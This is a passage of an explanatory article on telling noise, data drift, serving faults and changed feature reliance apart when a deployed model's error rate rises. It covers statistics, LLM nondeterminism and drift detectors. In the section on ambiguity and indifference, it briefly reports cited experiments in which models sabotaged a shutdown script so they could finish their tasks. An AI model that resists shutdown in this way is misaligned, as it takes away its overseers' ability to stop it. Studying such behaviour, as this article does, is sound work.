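# Drift, noise or a changed use of features: finding out why a deployed AI system misbehaves

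## What can change when a deployed model goes wrong

A deployed machine-learning model can start to make more mistakes than it used to. The rise may be chance, since measured error rates fluctuate even when nothing has changed. The data may have changed, because customers, markets and language change. The software that feeds data to the model may have developed a fault. Or the model may rely on a feature of the input that its designers never meant it to use, such as the background of a photograph when the task is to name the animal in it. These explanations call for different repairs, but any of them can produce the same rise in measured errors. The problem affects both classifiers, which sort inputs such as table rows or images into categories, and large language models (LLMs), which produce text in reply to text.

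### Training, deployment and labels

A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. In training, an algorithm runs the function on a large set of examples and adjusts the weights until the outputs come close to the correct answers, called labels. Deployment comes after training. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines deployment as beginning when a system goes into at least partial working operation.

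After deployment, a model may be frozen, which means its weights stay the same however many inputs it processes. Alternatively, its owners may update the weights, either by training the model again on newer examples or by continuing training from the old weights. The difference matters a good deal because if a frozen model gets worse, learning can't be the cause.

Counting a deployed model's errors requires labels for its current inputs, and these are hard to get. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) describe typical delays in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*. A bank may confirm a fraud only after an investigation or a chargeback (a reversed card payment), a subscription service learns that a customer has left only after a period of inactivity, and a borrower defaults months after the lending decision. Some labels never arrive. A bank that refuses a loan, for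 example, will not find out whether the applicant would have repaid it. With LLMs, Rao and colleagues note, evaluators who lack a trusted set of reference answers often have no reliable way to decide whether an output is correct. Many teams therefore monitor substitutes, mostly statistics of the incoming data, which according to Leest and colleagues correlate only weakly with actual loss of performance.

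### A model that marks urgent messages

In an invented example, a company receives several thousand customer messages a week, and a model marks each one as urgent or not urgent. The model receives the message text and a few recorded facts, such as the channel and the number of messages the customer has sent that day. Every week, staff label a random sample by deciding for themselves which messages were urgent. Outside the sample, a label may arrive late, when a customer complains about a slow reply, or never. If the model wrongly flags a routine message as urgent, the customer gets a fast answer and nobody has a reason to log the mistake.

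For months the model got 4% of the sampled messages wrong, counting both the urgent ones it missed and the routine ones it flagged. Then the error rate rose to 7%. The weekly report contains only this combined percentage.

Worked examples will show how four different sequences of events can each raise the figure from 4% to exactly 7%. Listing everything the model's output depends on helps to tell them apart.

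### What the output depends on

The output that a deployed model serves is a function of four things:

$$\hat{y} = f(w, c, x^*, r)$$

- $w$ is the weights.
- $c$ is the context and settings, meaning everything people or software supply besides the input itself. For the triage model this includes the cut-off score above which a message counts as urgent. For an LLM it includes the standing instructions in the prompt, any stored memory or retrieved documents, and settings such as the temperature, which controls how often the model picks a less probable word.
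- $x^*$ is the input as the model receives it. The asterisk follows Leest and colleagues, who separate the recorded value from the true value $x$. A customer writes $x$, and the software around the model turns it into $x^*$, sometimes badly.
- $r$ is randomness, for example the random draws by which an LLM chooses its next word. Many classifiers have none once training is over.

An error is a mismatch between $\hat{y}$ and $y$, the correct answer for what the customer really sent. The error rate is the probability of an error over all incoming messages. The company measures only the share of errors in a sample, so the selection of messages that staff happen to read adds a second source of chance.

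| Explanation | What moves | What might lie behind the rise to 7% | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Only $r$ and the luck of the sample | This week's sample held more hard messages than usual | Wait and measure again |
| Drift | The distribution of $x$, or the correct answers $y$ | A new product brings in messages of a sort that was rare in the training data | Retrain or recalibrate |
| Serving fault | $c$, or the step from $x$ to $x^*$ | A software update cuts long messages off after the first few lines | Repair the software |
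| Changed reliance | Usually $w$ | After further training, the output depends heavily on the channel a message came through | Remove the shortcut or roll back |

The last row, reliance, differs from the others because it is a property of the whole function, not one of its arguments. Reliance is how much the output changes when one feature of the input changes and the rest stays fixed. Further training can create it, and so can a prompt, without any change to the weights. It can also be in the model from the start and do no harm until the data change and it begins to cause errors. In that case the data have drifted and the model also relies on the wrong feature, so an investigator who stops after finding one of these will miss the other.

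With an LLM rented from a provider, the customer controls only some of the terms. According to OpenAI's *Advanced usage*, a page of its developer documentation, a developer who wants mostly repeatable outputs has to fix the seed (the starting number for the random draws) and keep the prompt, the temperature and the other parameters identical. Even then, changes on OpenAI's side can alter the outputs. To help customers track these changes, the service returns a code called the system fingerprint, which OpenAI's *reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* describes as an identifier for the current combination of weights, infrastructure and other configuration. The fingerprint therefore covers both $w$ and part of $c$. If it changes while every request parameter stays the same, something changed at the provider, but the developer can't tell from the code whether it was the weights.

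The company's own parts of an LLM product can also change unnoticed. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) lists prompt templates, retrieval pipelines (the software that looks up documents and adds them to the prompt) and the documents themselves, along with new model versions from the provider, as things that can alter behaviour with no visible change to the host application's code. A team that relied on its code history alone to rule out changes would miss all of these.

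Something similar happened to users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a run of complaints to three changes, all in $c$. On March 4 the company lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model works on a problem before answering. On March 26 it shipped a feature meant to clear old reasoning from a session once, after an hour of idleness. Because of a bug, the feature kept clearing reasoning on every later turn, which made the assistant forgetful and repetitive. On April 16 the company added an instruction to keep answers short, which later testing linked to a 3% drop on one evaluation. Only the second change was a bug in the ordinary sense. The lower effort setting was a deliberate decision that Anthropic later judged to be the wrong trade-off.

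The three changes affected different users on different dates, so together they looked like a broad and inconsistent decline. At first Anthropic found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback, and its internal tests did not reproduce the reported problems. Retraining would not have addressed the causes. The company reversed two of the changes and fixed the bug.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

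If the rise is noise, the company should leave the model alone and collect more labels. If the data has drifted, it should retrain the model on recent examples or recalibrate it, which changes only how the model's scores are converted into probabilities or decisions. If the fault is in serving, an engineer needs to fix the table, pipeline or setting. If further training has made the model rely on an unintended feature (a shortcut), the company can roll back to the previous version or train the shortcut out. Rolling back won't help if the previous version had the same shortcut.

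Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) observe in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* that most research on adapting to drift considers only retraining, although operators also routinely wait and monitor, or roll back to an earlier model. Their simulations penalized each policy for retraining. One test stream, about a million poker hands, hardly drifts. A policy that retrained on a fixed schedule did so 379 times on this stream and was no more accurate than a model left unchanged, so the retraining was wasted.

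Retraining can also do damage, most likely when the new data were produced by a fault. Leest and colleagues use the example of a music streaming service whose model predicts which subscribers will leave. If recorded listening falls, subscribers may really be listening less, in which case more of them will leave. Or a failed join, the operation that matches subscribers to their listening records, may have written zeros for people who listen as much as ever. The model receives much the same inputs in both cases.

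Some invented figures show what retraining does in the second situation. Out of 1,000 subscribers, 100 are truly inactive, and 60 of those will leave. The other 900 are active, and 4% of them will leave. The fault writes a zero for half of the active subscribers, so the records show 550 people with no activity. Of these, 60 + 18 = 78 will leave, or about 14%. A model retrained on these records learns that a subscriber with zero activity has a 14% chance of leaving, which is a fair estimate while the fault lasts. Once an engineer repairs the join, only the 100 truly inactive subscribers have zeros, but the model still puts their risk at 14% when it is 60%.

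Sadeghian and colleagues also call adapting to corrupted data "an error rather than a repair", but their simulations don't support the warning. In one test, they scrambled the features in a stream of about 539,000 airline records from a certain point onward. Two policies that could only retrain finished with net scores (correct predictions minus costs) of about 313,000 and 315,000, against 292,000 for their own framework, which can also roll back. The scrambling never stopped, so the test did not reach the stage at which the streaming service gets hurt. Retraining on a drift alarm also beat the untouched model by more on the clean stream (about 41,000) than on the corrupted one (about 23,000), so its lead need not have come from adapting to the corruption. Retraining on bad data is a hazard, but how much harm it does seems to depend on whether anyone later repairs the data.

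A wrong guess about the cause also spoils estimates of the error rate made while labels are missing. Leest and colleagues tried two estimation methods on the subscriber problem, scoring the model with F1, a measure between 0 and 1 that reflects both missed cases and false alarms. Importance weighting assumes that the population changed. It was off by 0.01 when that was true and by 0.16 when the real cause was a failed join. Optimal transport assumes that only the recording changed. It was off by 0.05 under the failed join and by 0.41 under a real change in behaviour. Assuming that performance had not changed gave errors of 0.09 and 0.12 in the same two situations, smaller than either method's error when its assumption was wrong.

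### The term "model drift"

Much of the trade literature groups all of these causes under the name "model drift". Holdsworth, Belcic and Stryker (2024), in *What is model drift?*, an explainer from IBM, use the term for any degradation caused by changes in the data or in the relation between inputs and outputs. Their types of drift include a pipeline that switches from dollars to euros. They also write that a model can "drift" from its original parameters, although none of the causes they list alters a parameter. Raza, in *Model Drift*, a page from the software company Splunk, describes a model that has drifted from its original goal or purpose, but the cause he gives is also changed data. In the research literature, *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025) separates "natural" drift, which comes from users and markets, from "unnatural" drift, which comes from pipeline errors and mismatched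 data formats. Rao and colleagues describe common terminology for monitoring deployed systems as still nascent, which seems fair.

The broad usage of "drift" can mislead because it describes a symptom but also suggests a cause. A team that hears "the model has drifted" is likely to retrain it, even if the pipeline has switched currencies and the sensible repair is a conversion step. IEEE's reference page *Concept drift* defines drift more narrowly, as a change in the joint distribution of features and labels, and adds that accuracy falls even though the model itself has not changed.

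From here on, "drift" means only a change in the data, not in the model. The change can be in the distribution of inputs, in the distribution of correct answers, or in the relation between them. Inputs here are what arrives from outside, before any software has handled it. For example, it is drift when customers begin to write longer messages. If customers write as they always did but an update cuts their messages short, the cause is a serving fault, even though the model receives different inputs.

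## Random variation and how to measure it

The triage model's measured error rate can rise from 4% to 7% in a week even when the model, its settings and the distribution of its inputs stay the same. This variation is noise. Some of it comes from the messages, since some weeks happen to have more hard ones than others. If the company used an LLM for triage, the outputs would also vary, even for the same message, because the software deliberately picks words at random and the server's arithmetic depends slightly on how it groups requests.

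### Which messages happen to arrive

Suppose staff label 100 messages a week. If each message has the same chance $p$ of an error, independently of the others, the number of errors follows the binomial distribution, which NIST's *Does the proportion of defectives meet requirements?* applies to defective items from a factory. The measured rate then has a standard deviation, which statisticians call the standard error, of

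$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For $p = 0.04$ and $n = 100$, the standard error is about 2 percentage points. If a model's true error rate stays at 4%, about 11% of such samples will contain seven or more errors, or roughly one week in nine.

When the company compares one week with another, both figures are uncertain. The usual test divides the gap between them by the standard error the gap would have if the true rate were the same in both weeks. On that assumption both samples estimate a single rate, so the formula, as MiniJMP's *Two Proportions Test* sets it out, pools them:

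$$z = \frac{\hat{p}_2 - \hat{p}_1}{\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the error rate in the two samples combined, 5.5% in this example. Researchers conventionally call a gap significant if $z$ is above 1.96 or below −1.96, because chance alone produces a gap that large in only 5% of comparisons.

| | 100 labels a week | 1,000 labels a week |
|---|---|---|
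| Errors before and after | 4 and 7 | 40 and 70 |
| Standard error of the gap | 3.2 points | 1.0 point |
| $z$ | 0.93 | 2.94 |
| How often chance gives a gap this large | About 35% | About 0.3% |
| 95% error bar around the 7% | 2% to 12% | 5.4% to 8.6% |

The formula relies on an approximation that needs large samples, so it may be inaccurate with as few as four errors. An exact calculation avoids this problem. If 11 errors are divided at random between two groups of 100 messages, the probability of a split at least as uneven as 7 to 4 is 54%. The small sample therefore provides even less evidence of a change than a $z$ of 0.93 suggests.

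The model may still have a problem. The error bar (the range of true rates that fit the data reasonably well) runs from 2% to 12%, so the true rate could have stayed at 4% or tripled. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 4% to 7%, the company would need about 900 labelled messages in each of the two weeks. With 1,000 labels per week, an observed rise of that size gives a $z$ of 2.94. Sampling luck is then an unlikely explanation, but drift, a serving fault or a change in how the model uses its features could each cause the rise.

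The calculation also assumes that the messages are independent. If thirty customers write about the same lost delivery van, the model will probably get most of those messages right or most of them wrong, so the true standard error is larger than the one the formula gives.

### Outputs drawn at random

An LLM computes a score for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the software then makes what *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes as a weighted random choice. Temperature $T$ controls the weights:

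$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

If "urgent" scores one point more than "routine" and no other token matters, the model answers "urgent" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5. At zero, the software picks the token with the highest score.

This variation needs separating from the luck of which messages arrive. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, does so with a standard identity, where $A$ is the score on question $x$ and $\varepsilon$ is the randomness in the output:

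$$\operatorname{Var}_{x,\varepsilon}[A] = \operatorname{Var}_x\big[\operatorname{E}_\varepsilon[A]\big] + \operatorname{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Var}_\varepsilon[A]\big]$$

Data variance, $\operatorname{Var}_x[\operatorname{E}_\varepsilon[A]]$, exists because some questions are harder than others. Prediction variance, $\operatorname{E}_x[\operatorname{Var}_\varepsilon[A]]$, exists because the model answers the same question differently on different runs.

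Two LLMs can each get 7% of messages wrong in different ways. One always fails on the same 7% of messages, while the other has a 7% chance of failing on any message. They can't be told apart from a single run, and both have the same standard error. Running the same messages again separates them, because the first LLM repeats its errors and the second makes new ones. Averaging $k$ runs divides the prediction variance by $k$ but doesn't change the data variance. If a classifier has no randomness in its outputs, only running it on more messages will reduce the standard error.

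Repeated runs can also give false confidence. In an example from Wang, one model answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and another answers 52. If both are deterministic, every rerun will show the same two-point lead. But a fresh set of 100 questions would typically move each score by about five points, so the lead is very weak evidence that the second model is better.

Comparing two models on the same questions removes much of the data variance, because similar models tend to get the same questions wrong. Wang calculates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models near 50% accuracy must differ by 11 points to pass the usual significance test if the comparison ignores the pairing. Pairing the questions and averaging repeated runs lowers this to between 2 and 4 points. The triage company can do the same when it compares two versions of its model, but it can't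 pair its 4% and 7% figures, because they come from different messages.

### The same request in a different batch

Even at temperature zero, an LLM often gives different answers to the same prompt because of rounding. Computers store the numbers in its calculations to a limited number of significant digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three digits, 1,250 + 4 rounds to 1,250, and adding another 4 gives 1,250 again. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,250 + 8 rounds to 1,260.

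Something must still change the order from one run to the next. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, argues that the cause isn't the unpredictable order in which the many cores of a graphics processor (GPU) finish their work, though this is a popular explanation. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gives results identical to the last bit, and the operations an LLM normally uses to produce text don't depend on which core finishes first.

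Outputs vary because the batch varies. A server processes requests from several users together, and its kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic, split long sums differently for batches of different sizes, which changes the rounding. The server always returns the same outputs for a given batch, but a user cannot control how many other people are sending requests, so the result is random from the user's side. The rounding differences are tiny and usually harmless, but they can change which token the model picks when the two highest-scoring tokens are almost tied. The model then continues from a different text.

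Thinking Machines Lab tested this with an open model, Qwen3-235B. It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and generated 1,000 tokens each time. The runs produced 80 distinct outputs, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City". After the engineers replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 outputs were identical.

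The fix makes serving slower. In Thinking Machines Lab's own timing test, a job that took 26 seconds with default settings took 42 with the faster of two deterministic versions. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that, in one case, a single request needing determinism cut the throughput of a batch of 11 by 56%, and suggests that such slowdowns may be why operators mostly keep deterministic serving for debugging and verification. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) notes that serving frameworks have begun to adopt the new kernels, but a company that rents an LLM shouldn't assume that its provider has switched them on.

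Factors other than batch size can also change the arithmetic. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) sent every request alone, so that grouping could not vary, and studied what happens when the server reuses stored work from an earlier request with the same beginning. This reuse changes how many tokens the server computes at once, which can alter the output. The paper also cites a finding that benchmark scores moved by up to 16.6 points when only the inference backend (the software that runs the model) changed. Such a shift belongs under $c$, the context and settings, and isn't noise in the sense used here, because it lasts as long as the new backend is in use.

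How much this variation matters to the triage company depends on the model's token probabilities. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared these probabilities across several GPUs, models and batch sizes, and found that they varied negligibly when near 0 or 1 but significantly between 0.2 and 0.8. A one-word verdict on a clear-cut message is therefore fairly unlikely to change between runs, while a long answer has more tokens at which it could diverge.

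### Small differences in long tasks

The longest outputs come from agents, LLM systems that use tools over many steps. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports 60,000 runs on 500 software-repair tasks, using three models in two software frameworks at two temperature settings, with ten runs of each combination per task. Across ten runs with identical settings, the gap between the lowest and highest share of tasks solved was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. Runs of the same task usually diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different strategies. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. The paper estimates that it would solve 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five.

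Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the spread in any of the configurations tested, and in one the spread rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points. It also lowered one agent's success rate, from 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 to 20.4% at zero. A team that lowers the temperature to get less noisy measurements may therefore be testing a system that performs differently from the one it deploys.

Scores on a single task can vary much more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, one model's score on the same task ranged from 0.000 to 0.679 across runs, although the testers reset the software to the same state each time. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend running each task several times independently and choosing the number of runs in advance with a power calculation, like the one that gave 900 messages above.

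### Control charts

Checking a model every week is a slightly different problem from comparing two samples, and engineers worked on it long before machine learning. Around 1920, the telephone equipment maker Western Electric found that repeatedly adjusting a process to offset its deviations from the average could make the output more variable. Suppose each week's deviation is an independent random number $e_t$ with variance $\sigma^2$, and a manager shifts the process by $-e_t$ to cancel it. The next deviation is then $e_{t+1} - e_t$, which has variance $2\sigma^2$. A team that moves the triage model's cut-off score after every bad week makes the same mistake.

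According to the entry *Shewhart, Walter Andrew* (2008) in the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography, the company gave the problem to the physicist Walter Shewhart, who devised the control chart in 1924. He distinguished chance causes, which produce the random variation built into a process, from assignable causes, which someone can find and remove. Once the assignable causes are gone, only a new process will reduce the variation further. Batch-dependent outputs fit this description fairly well, since rerunning the old kernels would never have made the outputs agree.

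A control chart plots a measurement over time around a centre line at its average. Limits lie three standard deviations above and below. For an error rate with average $\bar{p}$ and samples of size $n$, they are

$$\bar{p} \pm 3\sqrt{\frac{\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})}{n}}$$

With $\bar{p} = 4\%$ and 100 labels a week, the upper limit is 9.9%, so a week at 7% is no reason to investigate. With 1,000 labels, the limit is 5.9%, and 7% is well above it. Drawing on experience, Shewhart set the limit at three standard deviations to roughly balance the harm from false alarms against that from missed problems.

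He also recommended looking for runs, such as seven consecutive points above the centre line. This helps a company with few labels. If it checks 100 messages a week and finds a 7% error rate for seven weeks, it has 49 errors in 700 messages, when about 28 would be expected at a 4% error rate. The difference is about four standard deviations, although no single week would have crossed the limit.

Open Oregon's *12.1 Introduction to Control Charts* gives the risk of a point falling outside the control limits as about 3 in 1,000 when a process varies only by chance. That figure assumes a symmetric distribution, but counts of rare errors are lopsided. With 100 labels and a true error rate of 4%, the risk of crossing the upper limit alone is about 7 in 1,000.

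The chance of a false alarm grows with the number of charts. A company that tracks error rates separately by channel, language, product and type of customer can end up with 100 charts. Even at 3 in 1,000 per chart, the chance of at least one false alarm in any given week is 26% if the charts are independent. With the looser 5% standard, the chance is 64% with only 20 metrics. Stricter limits reduce false alarms but also delay the detection of real problems. It is often better to respond to an alarm by labeling a fresh sample for that metric, because a metric that stood out by luck will probably look normal the second time.

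### How much of the error is variance?

Error bars describe how uncertain a measured rate is. One can also ask how much of a model's error is itself inconsistent. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked this because they wanted to know how very capable AI will fail: by consistently pursuing a wrong goal, or by acting in ways that serve no goal at all. They split error into two parts,

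$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

where bias is a consistent departure from the correct answer and variance is scatter around the model's own average answer. Their main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the error that is variance, added up over questions $q_i$:

$$\text{Error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{Variance}(q_i)}{\sum_i \text{Error}(q_i)}$$

A value of 0 means every error is consistent, and 1 means every error is a deviation from what the model usually does. For multiple-choice questions, error was measured with cross-entropy, a penalty based on the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer. The model's average answer was calculated as a normalized geometric mean of its answers.

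They collected at least 30 samples per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models, on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning. When they split the answers to each science question at the median reasoning length, the half with longer reasoning had higher error-incoherence, although both halves were about equally accurate. They also found that larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, but they describe the second trend as noisy. Averaging $E$ answers from o4-mini reduced the variance in proportion to $1/E$ and did not change the bias. They conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than like pursuit of a stable wrong goal. However,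 they did not test a mechanism, and they warn that bias could dominate where the training objective itself is wrong.

Their variance also covers more than noise as defined here. For the science and general-knowledge questions, the 30 samples used ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt, with three samples per set. If one set reliably caused errors, those errors would still count as variance, even though they came from the context.

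Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, raise a more basic objection. Let $\hat{p}_g$ be the fraction of samples that give the correct answer and $\hat{p}_m$ the fraction that give the model's commonest answer. When each sample is a single letter, they show that the ratio for one question is approximately

$$\frac{1-\hat{p}_m}{1-\hat{p}_g}$$

If the most common answer is correct, the two fractions are equal and the ratio is 1, regardless of how often the model is wrong. A test that ran invented answers through the original code confirmed this. A model that was right 8 times out of 9 scored 1.000, the maximum, while one that gave the same wrong answer 8 times out of 9 scored 0.125. A model that spread its answers evenly over three options scored 0.940.

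The ratio can therefore rise simply because a model improves. Questions that a weak model always gets wrong in the same way add to the total error but not to the variance, so when a stronger model answers them correctly, the total error falls and the ratio rises. Graham and colleagues remeasured three families of open models on hard general-knowledge questions, using four other statistics, such as how often two answers to the same question disagree. All four fell from the smallest model to the largest in every family.

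The measure used for programming tasks has a similar property. If a model's code passes a given unit test with probability $q$, the error is $1-q$, the squared bias is $(1-q)^2$ and the variance is $q(1-q)$. The ratio of variance to error is therefore $q$, the pass rate.

The objection seems right about model size. It is weaker against the comparison of long and short reasoning on the same question, where accuracy barely differed. The ratio is still useful because it measures how much of a model's error voting could remove. If a model is right 8 times out of 9, for example, a majority vote over many samples would remove nearly all its errors. But "incoherent" is a misleading name for a model that is nearly always right.

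### Ambiguity and indifference

Graham and colleagues also argue that a model's answers may vary because the question is ambiguous or the model is indifferent, rather than because the model is inconsistent. A model may read an ambiguous question differently from one sample to the next. They cite experiments in which models sabotaged a shutdown script to finish their tasks, which looked like self-preservation. The behaviour largely disappeared once the prompt made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority. Indifference may explain the results of another study they cite, in which models varied in their choices of which country's citizens to save. When other researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

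In triage, a message such as "My parcel isn't here and I leave on Friday" may or may not be urgent, depending on a policy that nobody has written down. An LLM may label it urgent on one run and not urgent on another, and staff may switch between the two labels too. More samples would measure the switching more precisely, but the company would still need to decide what counts as urgent.

To exclude both explanations, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short, clear questions that either had high stakes or had an obviously desirable answer, and sampled each model 20 times on each. Another LLM sorted the 20 answers into groups that no single agent could sincerely hold together. If $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$, the spread is the entropy

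$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

The entropy is zero when all the answers are compatible, about 0.20 when one answer in 20 contradicts the rest, and 0.69 when they split evenly in two.

The 16 mainstream models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 0.06. Depending on the model, all 20 answers were compatible on 71% to 94% of the questions. Models trained further on narrow material did much worse. A version of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code averaged 0.89. When asked who it was, it gave five incompatible identities, while the original GPT-4.1 took the same position every time. Lost ability may explain some of this, since the insecure-code model also dropped 16 points on a mathematics test, but other retrained models contradicted themselves without any such loss. According to the paper, its choice of questions may favour mainstream models, whose training covers similar ground.

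### Errors that vanish on a second run

An engineer who reruns a failed request and gets the right answer can't conclude from that alone that the failure was noise. Suppose an LLM has a stable 1% tendency to mark urgent messages about invoices as routine. A single rerun will miss the error 99% of the time, and 20 reruns will all come out clean 82% of the time. It takes about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Graham and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their own 20 samples.

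Each occurrence of such an error is random, but its rate depends on the weights and the context, so a change to either can change the rate. If the LLM fails on 10 of 1,000 invoice messages before a change to the prompt and on 30 of 1,000 comparable messages after it, $z$ is about 3.2. All 30 failures may disappear on a rerun, even though the new prompt probably caused about 20 of them. So the engineer has to compare rates over many runs, with and without the suspected cause. Tests of whether a provider has changed the model behind an API likewise have to compare distributions of outputs.

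Assuming that errors have no cause because they look random is equally risky. The 80 versions of Feynman's life looked random, but their exact cause was the order of additions. The insecure-code model's contradictions appeared after a known change to its weights. A compiler bug, described later, also produced errors that looked random. If the triage model is a classifier with no random element, it will get the same input wrong every time, so chance affects only which messages arrive and which of them staff label.

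## Drift: changes in the data the model meets

With 1,000 labels a week, luck is unlikely to explain a rise from 4% to 7%. Drift is an obvious explanation to check next, because a frozen model can make more mistakes when the data change, even though it treats each message exactly as before.

### Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

Let $x$ be a message and $y$ its correct answer. The joint distribution $P(x,y)$ gives the probability of each combination, and it factors in two ways:

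$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$$

*Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) reviews how researchers categorize these changes and distinguishes the main kinds of drift by the factor that changes.

| Kind | What changes | What stays fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $P(x)$ | $P(y \mid x)$ | Customers send more long messages |
| Label shift | $P(y)$ | $P(x \mid y)$ | A postal strike doubles the share of urgent messages, which read much as urgent messages always did |
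| Concept drift | $P(y \mid x)$ | $P(x)$, in the pure case | The company promises refunds within a day, so refund questions that could once wait become urgent |

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates covariate shift with a model that is trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then applied to cartoons. The correct label for a cartoon cat is still "cat", but the training data contained nothing like it.

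The categories overlap more than the table suggests. Suppose 30% of urgent messages and 10% of routine ones mention Friday. If 10% of all messages are urgent, then 25% of those that mention Friday are urgent. If a strike doubles the urgent share to 20%, that figure rises to 43%. The definition of "urgent" is the same, but a model that sees only whether a message mentions Friday should now give a different estimate. If the model sees the full message, and that is enough to determine whether it is urgent, the strike changes only the mix of messages, so the label shift is also a covariate shift. Whether a change looks like concept drift therefore depends partly on how much information the model's inputs contain.

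### How drift detectors work

The simplest detectors compare one feature at a time. For a numeric feature such as message length, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

$$Z = \max_z \left| F_{\text{old}}(z) - F_{\text{new}}(z) \right|$$

Here $F(z)$ is the share of messages no longer than $z$. If 80% of messages used to be short and only 50% are now, the gap at the boundary between short and long is 0.30. With 100 messages in each sample, a gap above about 0.19 is significant at the 5% level. Testing many features produces more false alarms, so *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 20 features the threshold rises to about 0.26, and the test would probably still detect the change in length. The test needs no labels, whereas detecting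 the rise in errors took about 900 labels a week.

Another method trains a "domain classifier" to tell old data from new. The investigator trains it on half of each sample and tests it on the other half. If nothing has changed, it should get about 50% right, and a binomial test shows whether it did better than that. Rabanser and colleagues simulated many shifts in two image datasets. The domain classifier detected 21% of the shifts with 100 new images and 67% with 10,000. Comparing the deployed model's output probabilities on old and new data, one class at a time, detected 47% and 79%. But the domain classifier can also rank the inputs that look most unlike the old data, so that a person can inspect them.

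None of these comparisons uses the correct answers, so they can't detect a pure concept drift. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) gradually weakened the link between one feature and the outcome while leaving the inputs alone. The classifier's precision (the share of its positive predictions that are right) fell substantially. At all 20 steps, KS tests found no significant change, and a second distance measure stayed far below its alarm threshold on the affected feature.

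If labels are available, a team can track the model's errors directly. One rule, from *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026), raises an alarm only when the running average loss exceeds its original level by more than a chosen tolerance. Such a rule detects harmful changes, but it can't distinguish concept drift from a harder mix of inputs.

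Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, tried to separate the two with a standard identity from information theory. Let $Z$ record whether an example comes from the old period or the new one:

$$I(Z; X, Y) = I(Z; X) + I(Z; Y \mid X)$$

The term $I(Z;X)$ measures how much the input alone reveals about the period. The term $I(Z;Y \mid X)$ measures how much more the correct answer reveals, and it is zero if $P(y \mid x)$ has not changed, however much the inputs have changed. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to fraud records. Its classifier showed no significant loss of performance over time. Stable performance does not rule out concept drift, so the study also checked whether knowing the label helped to identify the period.

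Oda compared detectors on artificial data streams with a known change halfway through. A domain classifier missed every concept drift. The detectors that monitor errors also raised alarms under pure covariate shift, and one of them, DDM, raised alarms in 80% of runs with no change. Oda's own detector had no false alarms in 40 runs and identified the right kind of drift each time, though it needed 500 to 1,650 examples to respond. Any delay in the labels delayed its detection of concept drift by the same amount.

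How much retraining helped depended on the type of drift. It raised accuracy from 60.4% to 86.2% after one concept drift, but only from 89.4% to 89.6% after the covariate shift, where it used 2,000 labels. These are small synthetic problems, and a covariate shift can do much more damage than this one did. Oda's detector also returns "incomparable" when the data from two periods barely overlap. If no old message resembles the new ones, there is no way to tell from the data whether the answers to such messages have changed.

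### A rise caused by message length

Suppose the triage model gets 2% of short messages and 12% of long ones wrong, in both weeks. Only the mix changes.

| | Share before | Share after | Error rate | Contribution before | Contribution after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short messages | 80% | 50% | 2% | 1.6 points | 1.0 point |
| Long messages | 20% | 50% | 12% | 2.4 points | 6.0 points |
| All messages | 100% | 100% | | 4% | 7% |

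The total rises from 4% to 7% with the model no worse on either kind. In general, if group $g$ has share $\pi_g$ and error rate $e_g$, with 0 for before and 1 for after, the change splits into a mix term and a within-group term:

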